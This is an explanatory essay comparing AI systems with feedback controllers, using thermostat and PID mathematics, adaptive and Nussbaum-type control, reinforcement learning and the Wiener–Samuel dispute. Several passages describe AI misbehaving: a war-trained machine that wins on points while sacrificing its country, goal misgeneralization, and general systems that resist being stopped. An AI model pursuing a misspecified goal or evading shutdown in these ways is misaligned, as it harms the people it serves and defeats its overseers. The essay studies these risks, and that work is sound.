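# Whether learned goals, world models and generality make AI a difference in kind from feedback controllers

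## Feedback controllers, AI agents and what is in dispute

Automatic control is the branch of engineering that designs machines to regulate a process without a person at the controls. A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, an autopilot holds an aircraft on a heading, and a single pulp mill may contain thousands of devices that keep its pressures and flows at the levels operators want. Hägglund (2021) treats all of these as one problem with one theory in *Automatic Control*, a set of lecture notes from Lund University. Hirschman (2022), in *Autopilot*, dates the first autopilot to 1912, so engineers have had generations to learn how such devices fail.

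AI systems also take in information and act on it without a person directing each step. This is especially true of AI agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a task and today usually run on a language model. Researchers disagree about whether the record of feedback controllers is any guide to the risks of AI systems. On the continuum view, AI differs from earlier controllers only in degree, so their record is the natural place to start. On the difference-in-kind view, AI has properties that make earlier failure rates uninformative about its main risks. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had a version of this dispute in 1960.

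### The feedback loop

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the gap. Engineers call the target the setpoint and the physical process under control the plant, a term that covers even a room.

The crudest version switches the heating fully on below the setpoint and fully off above it. Hägglund compares this to driving with only "no gas" and "full gas" available: the average speed comes out right, but the car surges and slows the whole way. A gentler rule makes the heat proportional to the gap. Suppose the setpoint is 20 degrees, the air outside is at 0, and the room is at temperature $T$. The heater delivers $K(20-T)$ units of heat, and the room loses $L \times T$ units through its walls. The temperature stops changing when the two are equal:

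$$K(20-T) = LT, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{20K}{K+L}.$$

With $K=4$ and $L=1$, the room settles at 16 degrees, where the gap is 4 degrees and the heater delivers 16 units of heat, as much as the room loses. It cannot settle at 20, because a proportional controller has no output when the gap is zero, so the heater would be off while the room kept losing heat.

Raising $K$ shrinks the shortfall (with $K=19$ the room reaches 19 degrees) but never removes it, and in most real plants a high gain can cause oscillation or instability. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the example of a plant more sluggish than this room. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave its output 50, 33 and 17 per cent short of the target, with more oscillation at each increase. At a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

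Another remedy is to add a constant 20 units of heat, the amount the room loses at 20 degrees. Operators of early controllers adjusted such an offset by hand. A fixed offset works until the weather changes. If the outside air drops to −10, the same heater and offset hold the room at only 18.

An integral term adjusts the offset automatically. Write $e$ for the gap, $20-T$, and let the heat be

$$u = Ke + k_i \int e \, dt,$$

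where the integral is a running total of past error and $k_i$ sets how strongly it counts. Now suppose the room has settled at some temperature other than 20. The gap is constant and not zero, so the running total keeps growing or shrinking, so the heat keeps changing, so the room has not settled after all. The only place it can settle is 20 degrees. There the proportional part contributes nothing and the integral part supplies the full 20 units. When the outside air falls to −10 the total climbs until it supplies 30, though the controller has no outdoor thermometer and no figure for $L$.

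Åström and Murray point out that this proof holds even if the plant is nonlinear. However, it assumes that the loop settles and does not prove that it will. If $k_i$ is too large, the loop oscillates and may become unstable, and a heater with a maximum output of 25 units cannot hold 20 degrees in that frost.

Adding a term for how fast the error is changing gives the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Much of what industry knows about controllers therefore comes from machines not much more complicated than this heater.

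### Six machines, from the thermostat to the agent

Several machines that fall between the heater and a current AI agent also count, or might count, as controllers. They differ in who sets the goal, what information they have about their surroundings, and what changes once they are in use.

The occupant sets a **thermostat**'s goal by turning a dial. The device reads only the temperature at its sensor and doesn't represent walls or weather. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, class it as having no model of outcomes, because whatever its designer understood about heat is already implicit in the design. After installation, the setpoint can change, and so does the running total of error in a version with an integral term, but the rule that turns readings into heat stays the same.

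An **autopilot** has more sensors and more dials. FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, describes what happens when the pilot enters a heading of 270 degrees. The system reads the current heading and bank angle, works out the direction and amount of turn, picks a bank angle of usually no more than 30 degrees, and drives the motors that move the control surfaces. The pilot chooses every target, and the autopilot follows it literally. In heading mode it does not follow the route in the navigation computer and flies the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot commands a faster climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. The control laws stay fixed during flight even when modes and targets change.

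An **adaptive controller** changes its own settings while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition of a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. Engineers wanted such controllers for flight, because a fast aircraft meets such a wide range of conditions that any one set of controller gains suits only a small part of them. In the usual design, an engineer writes a reference model, a formula for how the controlled system should respond to commands, and the controller adjusts its gains to reduce the difference between that response and the real one.

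*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where the friction in a joint-like system suddenly falls to a hundredth of its former value. The gains change rapidly and the output keeps following its commanded path. The machine therefore learns in service, but within limits. Its goal is still given by the engineer's reference model and the operator's commands, and the guarantee of good tracking assumes that some setting of the available gains would make the plant behave like the reference model. Even within those limits, adaptation could go wrong. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that engineers soon found the first popular adjustment rule could make a loop unstable, and that much of the field's later work went into proving stability and then into robustness against disturbances the proofs had left out.

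**Model predictive control** plans several steps ahead. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the controller uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over those steps, applies only the first action, measures again and recalculates. A predictive heater with a weather forecast could start warming the room before a cold night, which no thermostat can do. Engineers write the goal as a cost function to minimise, along with hard limits such as a maximum temperature. The method originated in chemical engineering in the 1970s, where explicit limits mattered for safety and processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. It now runs on robots tens or hundreds of times a second. In the basic version, the controller updates its plan at every step but not the model or cost function that the engineers gave it.

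The next machine is a **policy trained by reinforcement learning**. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and a thermostat has one too. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a policy by trial and error instead of writing it. The designer specifies a reward, a number that the system receives after each action; for the heater it might be minus the squared gap to 20 degrees, minus the cost of the fuel. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total of future rewards,

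$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A common method trains two neural networks side by side. One estimates how much future reward follows from each action in each situation. The other is the policy, and the training procedure nudges its parameters towards actions that the first network scores highly. Repeated over many trials, often millions of them in a simulator, this can yield a very good policy. The setpoint may then appear nowhere in the finished network, because the designer used it only to compute the reward.

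Vernade and colleagues think control theory and reinforcement learning address the same underlying problem but have different cultures. Control engineers generally want a mathematical certificate that the running system is stable or safe, while reinforcement-learning researchers look for performance on benchmarks. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, which allows many fresh attempts, with adaptive control, where the controller has to learn on the real plant as it runs and "you get one go."

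Learned policies have already controlled real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ran cooling plants on a university campus and in a complex of shops, flats and restaurants. Every five minutes, the system took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings for the cooling plant. Its reward was the negative of energy use, and comfort and safety requirements were expressed as limits on particular settings and readings. The system sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, used neural networks to predict the consequences of each, discarded those predicted to breach a limit, and chose among the rest mainly by predicted energy use. It then sent the chosen settings to ordinary feedback controllers. Energy use fell by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the complex, compared with the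 rule-based controller already in place. The networks were retrained each day on all the data collected so far, so the policy kept changing while in use, whereas many other learned policies are fixed after training.

The line between reinforcement learning and predictive control is not sharp. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two buildings as a case of reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google, call their core algorithm similar to the data-centre one. The label may matter less than it seems to, because both reinforcement learning and predictive control can score candidate actions by their predicted consequences. Luo and colleagues claim that the advantage of their method is that nobody has to build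 and maintain a detailed physical model of each building.

The last machine is the **language-model agent**. A language model is a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through it and adjusts its parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that came next. Developers don't program in grammar or chemistry, but the parameters can come to encode anything that improves prediction. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers add post-training, which typically includes practice on example answers and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text it writes is the action, and the reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program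 that checks whether the model's code runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from increasing model size.

To make an agent, a developer connects such a model to tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current agents as a large general model with added software for memory, reasoning and tool use. The software gives the model a task, runs the commands that the model writes, feeds the results back as more text, and repeats, which is in outline a feedback loop. The user states the goal in words ("find out why this program crashes and fix it"), and how the agent interprets them depends on training that the developer shaped and the user cannot inspect. The agent's information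 about its surroundings comes from its parameters, which were set in training, and from its context, which includes the instructions, the files and the output of the last command. Once the agent is in service, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, but its context changes at every step and can change its behaviour a great deal.

The progression from thermostat to AI agent is thus not an increase on every measure. Adaptive controllers have revised their own parameters during operation since the 1950s, and most language-model agents do not, so learning after deployment cannot be what sets AI apart. Miehling and colleagues rate a language model's adaptation, which happens only through context, below that of a robotic gripper that updates its own parameters. They also rate its model of outcomes below an autonomous car's because, in their view, it holds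 correlations between prompts and responses, while the car models the effects of steering and braking. That rating applies to the language model alone, and they argue that an agent that acts and sees the results can acquire causal knowledge that the model alone lacks.

### Two meanings of "difference in kind"

Someone who calls AI different in kind from a controller may be making a claim about mechanism, that AI works differently inside. They may instead be making a claim about prediction, that AI is different enough that we can no longer use the failure rates of earlier machines to judge what to expect from it. It is easy to treat these claims as the same, and much of the argument about thermostats and AI seems to do so.

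The difference in mechanism is hard to dispute. A proportional-integral controller's whole rule fits on one line, while a language model's rule is far too long for anyone to write out. Scales of agency do little to settle the dispute over risk. Miehling and colleagues treat agency as a spectrum but exclude the thermostat, because it cannot adapt when the effects of its actions change. Both views of the risk are compatible with a spectrum that has a cut-off.

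The size of a change in mechanism does not always show whether a system's past record still predicts its behaviour. With the sluggish plant from Åström and Murray, an engineer who had tried gains of 1, 2 and 5 would have seen the error fall each time and might well have expected it to fall further at 8, where the loop in fact goes unstable. Only one number in the mechanism had changed. In the cooled buildings, neural networks replaced the written rules in the supervisory layer, a much larger change, but the pumps, valves and sensors below it stayed the same. There is no obvious reason for a valve to stick more often because a neural network chose the setpoint, so the old record is still a good guide to that sort of failure.

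The dispute is about prediction. People who compare AI to thermostats and autopilots are relying on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a class of past cases, called the reference class. The continuum view depends on earlier controllers being a usable reference class for AI, and one can hold it while accepting every difference in mechanism between the two. Earlier controllers may also be a usable reference class for some failures and not others. For example, the FAA handbook warns of pilots who lose track of whether the autopilot is flying the aircraft. People who supervise AI agents could plausibly make the same mistake for the same reasons, even if other failures of agents had no precedent.

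Those who think the record stops applying to AI systems point to four properties. An AI system gets its goals from training, whereas a designer or operator chooses a controller's setpoint. An AI system can plan with a world model, which is information inside it that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and which it learned rather than received from an engineer. It can model its overseers, meaning the people and programs that test, grade or monitor it, or that can correct it. It can also apply what it learns in one domain to others, including some that nobody considered when testing it.

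Learned goals, world models or generality can each support the difference-in-kind view only if earlier controllers lacked that property, or had too little of it to affect their track record. The property must also lead to failures whose frequency cannot be estimated from that record. A new property that did not change failure rates would be only a difference of mechanism.

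## The argument that AI is a more general controller

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener (1960) opposed the continuum view on the question of risk, although his book *Cybernetics* had treated control in living things and in machines as one subject. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this also tended to assume that they could interfere with a machine whenever they liked. Wiener thought nineteenth-century machines had been less hazardous because they supplied only power. The newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, and he argued that assumptions which had "seemed axiomatic a generation ago" did not apply to them.

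Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces on each side and their freedom to move, and it picks the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviews past games and changes the weights to favour whatever went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

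Wiener also worried that a machine could work so fast that it finished its task long before anyone understood what it was doing, so people able to stop it wouldn't know when to. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This argument doesn't depend on learning and applied equally to the automatic controllers of 1960, so it gives no reason to disregard their record.

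Wiener's argument about purpose depends on learning. He imagined a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to train on a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might learn a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival.

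Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He denied that a machine has a will, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer specified.

Both men could find support in the program. In a 1959 paper, Samuel explained that he gave the machine the rules, "a sense of direction" and a redundant, incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a position. The machine learned these weights in 8 or 10 hours of play and then played better than he did. The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in is true of every machine if "put in" covers everything that training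 produces, but then it does not help predict what a machine will do. If "put in" covers only what the programmer wrote, the learned weights are a counterexample.

However, the weights were only a means to the goal Samuel had chosen, which was to win at checkers. He could not foresee the program's moves or reliably beat it, but it still played to win. His reply is therefore persuasive about where the goal came from, at least for a program whose author wrote the goal down, but it does not answer Wiener's point about foresight. The checkers program is also a poor guide to a machine that acquires both its goal and its methods through training.

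Two decades later, Samuel (1981) thought events had settled the matter. *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". This argument from a base rate seems fair for the computers of 1960 to 1981. But the same comment gives a reason not to extend it too far, because it shows that the computers of 1952 were a poor guide to what later computers could do. Samuel points out that Wiener was complacent about computers in 1952 partly because he thought they would always be severely limited, and that he did not foresee how much faster, cheaper and more complex they would become.

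### A classification of purposeful behaviour

The case for continuity is older than this exchange, and Wiener helped make it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, whatever the behaving thing is made of. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

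The classification is a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion has no final state to reach. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way (a snake's strike is too fast for that). Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows the source of a stimulus, but a cat runs to where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the stone's path as well as the target's. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this second-order prediction.

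A thermostat falls into the same non-predictive category as the amoeba, while a model predictive controller falls into the predictive category with the cat. A language-model agent that plans a repair to a program would be a more advanced member of the predictive category, and it doesn't seem to need a separate one.

The classification also helped researchers apply knowledge of machine failures to living things. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to the mouth. This similarity led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, even though people's insides have almost nothing in common with a torpedo's.

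This is some evidence that failures caused by feedback will occur wherever there is feedback, but it does not show that everything on the same branch shares all its failures. The method deliberately leaves out internal organisation, and Rosenblueth and colleagues add that studying the internals reveals deep differences. The classification also does not account for where a goal came from. A torpedo that engineers built to seek ships would be on the same branch as one that was trained on ships but learned to seek something that usually accompanies them, a failure that AI researchers call goal misgeneralization.

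Differences along a single scale can also be abrupt. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the discontinuity between humans and other mammals may lie partly in the order of prediction each can manage, with rats and dogs limited to low orders.

### One equation for control and reinforcement learning

The mathematical case for continuity is tighter. In optimal control, engineers look for the actions that minimise a total cost over time. Let $x$ be the state of the plant, $u$ an action, $c(x,u)$ the cost of one step and $x'$ the state that follows. Write $J^*(x)$ for the lowest expected total cost from $x$ onwards, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

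$$J^*(x) = \min_u \left( c(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[J^*(x')\right] \right).$$

In words, the least possible cost from here is the cost of the best next step plus the discounted least cost from wherever that step leads. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, and its best achievable total $V^*$ satisfies

$$V^*(x) = \max_u \left( r(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(x')\right] \right).$$

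If reward equals minus cost, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing cost. So $V^* = -J^*$ in every state, and the same action is best in both equations.

A toy heater illustrates this. The room is warm after any step with the heater on and cold after any step with it off. Each step in a cold room adds 3 to the cost, each step of heating adds 1, and $\gamma$ is ½. If the heater is always on, the total cost from a warm room is $J = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}J$, which gives 2, and the total from a cold room is $3 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = 5$. Switching off for one step would raise these totals to 2.5 and 5.5, so always heating is the best policy. With rewards instead of costs, the totals become −2 and −5, and the best policy is the same.

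*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) explains the connection to control engineers. It divides control problems into tracking, where the output should match a reference, and optimisation, where the aim is to maximise or minimise some quantity. Tracking needs a reference, which is often unavailable. The designer of a walking robot may be unable to say where each limb should be at each moment, but can still specify that the robot should move forward without losing its balance or damaging itself. Most adaptive methods at the time dealt with tracking. Almost all of the few that dealt with optimisation estimated a model of the plant and recomputed the controls from it at each step, which took a lot of computation.

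Q-learning, the method that Sutton and colleagues concentrate on, does without the model. It keeps an estimate $Q(x,u)$ of the total reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \beta\left( r + \gamma \max_{v} Q(x',v) - Q(x,u) \right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. For the toy heater, the estimates converge to −2 for on and −2.5 for off in a warm room, and to −5 and −5.5 in a cold one. These are the totals above with the sign reversed, and the learner reaches them without any description of the heater. The proof of convergence requires, among other things, that it keep trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a direct form of adaptive optimal control. As far as the mathematics goes, then,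 a policy trained by reinforcement learning really is a more general controller.

AI and feedback controllers don't necessarily have the same risks just because the Bellman equation describes both. The equation applies whatever the reward measures. If someone enters the 3-unit penalty for a cold room with the wrong sign, solving the equation gives a policy that never turns the heater on, which is optimal for the reward as entered. Similarly, Wiener's war machine could solve its Bellman equation perfectly and still sacrifice the country.

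The equation also describes the best policy, which training may only approximate. The convergence proof applies to a table with one entry for each state and action. Large problems need a more compact representation, such as a neural network, and Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how the guarantee extended to those. Two systems may approximate the same solution and still behave differently where their approximations are poor, often in situations that were rare in training.

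The argument also has a gap on the controllers' side, because the shared equation connects reinforcement learning to optimal control, while much of the automation record comes from trackers such as PID controllers. Sutton and colleagues were promoting an optimisation method, but they acknowledge that tracking had proved easier to analyse and had produced more reliable controllers for many applications. The difference would have mattered to Wiener's factory owner, since a controller with a setpoint of 1,000 bottles a day eases off at 1,000, but one that maximises output has no such stopping point unless its objective includes the cost of unsold bottles.

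For a language-model agent, the formal link covers only the reinforcement learning in post-training. During pretraining, the model's guesses have no effect on the text that comes next, so it has no plant to control.

### A heater that starts to cool

Thermostats, trained policies and people can also be compared by what they would do if their actions began to have different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy in that case. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

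Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, against 0.3 for choosing left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the ice would then choose left, because it would probably slip to the right.

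The test is fair only if the mouse knows about the ice. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that comes before a system settles on its policy, which the system can take into account, from a change that comes afterwards without its knowledge.

For a thermostat, the equivalent change is a heater that starts to cool the room. An existing thermostat does not adapt. The proportional controller from earlier, with $K=4$, $L=1$ and the outside air at 0, starts with the room at 16 degrees. It calls for heat because the room is below the set point, but the device removes heat and the gap widens. If the device can move at most 25 units, the room ends up at −25 degrees with the controller's output at its maximum.

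The thermostat together with its designers does adapt, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, since training with a cooling device would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is fixed once training ends.

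Suppose the toy heater's device starts cooling instead of heating, so that the room is cold at the next step whether the device is on or off. A frozen policy leaves it on for ever and incurs a penalty of 4 units a step. If Q-learning is still running, with $\beta$ at ½, and always takes the action with the higher estimate, its estimate for "on" in a cold room falls from −5 to −5.75 after one step. That is below the −5.5 for "off", so it turns the device off. After three steps off, the device comes on once more and then stays off. The room is still cold, but the learner no longer wastes fuel.

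Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Samuel told Wiener something similar, but when that process is training, the resulting "intentions" need not be those of any person.

### Controllers for actuators of unknown sign

The thermostat fails because its designer decided in advance which way the heater would work. Early adaptive controllers depended on similar knowledge. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, start from a plant whose output $y$ should go to zero. In slightly simplified notation,

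$$\dot y = ay + bu,$$

and the controller has neither $a$ nor $b$. The sign of $b$ is the control direction, and it is what the rewired heater reverses. If $b$ is positive, a simple rule works. The controller applies $u = -ky$ and lets the gain $k$ grow for as long as $y$ is not zero. If $b$ is negative, the same rule pushes the output further from zero, harder and harder.

*Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts how this obstacle fell. The control theorist Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could handle both signs. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that the conjecture was false. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, give an example of a controller of Nussbaum's type:

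$$u = y\,z^2\cos z, \qquad \dot z = y^2.$$

Here $z$ is a running total of squared error, so it never decreases. As it grows, $z^2\cos z$ swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, harder each time. Once it reaches a direction and strength that work, the error shrinks, $z$ stops growing and the controller keeps that setting.

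The proof that it always gets there is short. Multiply the plant equation by $y$ and replace $y^2$ with $\dot z$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}y^2 = \left(a + b z^2 \cos z\right)\dot z.$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 = az + b\left(z^2 \sin z + 2z\cos z - 2\sin z\right) + \text{constant}.$$

If $z$ grew without limit, the term $bz^2\sin z$ would come to dominate the others. Because $\sin z$ keeps changing sign, that term would eventually make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of $b$. But the left-hand side is a square and cannot be negative. So $z$ must stay bounded, and a few more steps show that $y$ goes to zero. The argument holds from any starting values of $y$ and $z$, so it also covers a heater that reverses once while the controller is running.

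Controllers that can pass this test have therefore existed since 1983, though the plant's output can become very large in the process. Fu and Barmish simulate a related controller on a plant that starts at 1, with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and the output peaks at 300,000. They also show that a small, persistent measurement error can keep $z$ growing and destabilise a Nussbaum-type loop. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a counterexample showing that the method can fail when a plant has several actuators of unknown sign, or when the signs vary over time.

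### Language-model agents and the test

A Nussbaum-type controller can learn that its actuator has reversed only by making errors. Kenton and colleagues note that a person can simply be told about a change. A language-model agent can also be told, because its context can change even though its parameters are usually frozen.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes two models using a tool that computes the distance between coordinates. The tool began to require a value of 3 instead of 2 for one of its settings, and its error message stated the new value. One model, trained by reinforcement learning, sent the request again with the right setting. The other, trained to imitate example answers, ignored the message and kept its old assumptions. These are single transcripts, so they show that a frozen model can adapt to such a change or fail to, but not how often it does either.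 The change was also easy to handle because the error message contained the fix.

Finding an undisclosed change is harder. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests seven language models on pairs of command-line tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same objective, but the second environment breaks an assumption behind a strategy that worked in the first. The agent gets no warning, so it has to detect the problem, revise its approach and finish the task. The difference between its scores on the two tasks measures how well it adapts. Training on altered environments improved performance on new alterations, and so did training models to reason explicitly about the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or verifying. The gains carried over to another command-line benchmark. Adaptation in language-model agents thus seems to be a matter of degree, and training can improve it.

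The proof for the Nussbaum-type controller covers only uncertainty about two numbers in one equation. A language-model agent may cope with a moved file, a renamed command or a heater that now cools, but no proof covers any of these cases.

### Whether the result is a line or a scale

Each run of the test gives a yes or a no, but which systems pass depends on the change being tested, so the test does not draw a fixed line between agents and everything else. Suppose that the heater loses half its power. A proportional-integral controller raises its output from 20 units to 40 and the room returns to 20 degrees, provided that the weakened heater can still deliver enough heat. The same controller cannot handle a reversed heater, while a Nussbaum-type controller can handle both changes. Systems therefore differ by degree in the range of changes to which they can adjust.

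Where the line falls also depends on what one counts as the system's policy. One could call the Nussbaum-type controller's policy fixed because its formula never changes, or one could treat its gain as the policy, in which case the policy changes when the gain changes sign. The same choice arises for a language model with frozen parameters and a changing context. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any verdict on whether a system has agency depends on choices like these. Its main example is again a thermostat, whose boundary and goal one can define in several ways. Moving the boundary to include the thermostat's designers changes Kenton and colleagues' verdict.

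*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a scale of agency based on how many parts of its own control architecture a system can alter while it runs. A system might adapt its parameters, switch strategies, reconfigure its workflow or revise its objectives. A system with a fixed control law can be fully autonomous and still have no agency on this scale. The scale can rank a modest adaptive controller above a frozen neural network that flies an aircraft far better, so it does not measure capability.

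A controller's generality affects its risk because adjusting to changes includes adjusting to interference. Suppose someone sets a proportional-integral thermostat to 30 degrees by mistake, and another person opens a window to cool the room. The controller raises the heat, working against the person even though it has no model of them. It can compensate for so few kinds of change that unplugging it always works. Kenton and colleagues study agents partly because competent pursuit of a goal can become dangerous outside the conditions that designers anticipated. The more kinds of change a system can compensate for, the fewer easy ways there are to stop it when its goal is wrong. Experience with thermostats and autopilots comes from systems narrow enough that unplugging them or switching to manual control is usually enough to stop them.

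### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known recent case for continuity, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), does not depend on control theory. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, but they do not consider it unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

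Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about speed. People invent a method, turn it into products and then adopt those products, and each stage has its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They do not assume that progress will stop, and the world they describe has far more advanced AI than existed in 2025. They call the essay a statement of a worldview and describe its forecast as a median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it.

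This argument could be right even if AI systems had nothing in common with thermostats, and the Bellman equation doesn't support it. If AI enters dangerous work gradually, its failures there will be few at first, and people can build a record of how often AI itself fails instead of relying on the record for autopilots. That would not help much with failures inside AI companies, which use their own systems before anyone else adopts them. A history of slow adoption also doesn't show that a system with learned goals will stay controllable.

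Later statements have made the claim more precise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and they warn that anyone who came round to their thesis out of disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters because past technologies offer no obvious base rate for such a discontinuity. The episode notes for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) summarise the position as the view that AI is close enough to past revolutionary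 technologies for people to have a road map. This is a claim about prediction, which the continuum view needs.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it would not make the essay false. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes the more substantial objection that AI is fully general. The car changed transport but not the way baristas make coffee. If AI can do everything better than a person, and whatever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI will also take any new jobs it creates.

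The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge. theahura defends the premise about capability by arguing that developers can record people doing almost any task and train on the recordings, and regards this premise as the only fundamental disagreement left. But Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the premise that better systems end up doing the job, at least on any short timescale, because they expect adoption to lag far behind capability. The reply is about employment, and theahura sets aside whether AI's goals are aligned because, in theahura's view, that is not what makes the technology unique. Generality matters to safety for a different reason. Engineers know roughly where cars will operate and can collect accident figures for those conditions, but they cannot do the same in advance for a machine that may take up almost any task.

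## Learned goals compared with designed setpoints

### How a goal enters each machine

A thermostat stores the number on its dial and subtracts each temperature reading from it. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 changes only that number. The goal has a known location, where anyone can read or replace it.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such location. Suppose the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which takes action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$. In one simple method, the system attempts the task, the designer's program computes the total reward $R$, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters for every action in the attempt:

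$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

Here $b$ is the average reward of recent attempts, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. An attempt's actions become more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. The reward is only a multiplier, so it carries no information about which feature of the situation made the attempt succeed. Once training ends, the designer can delete the program that computed the reward.

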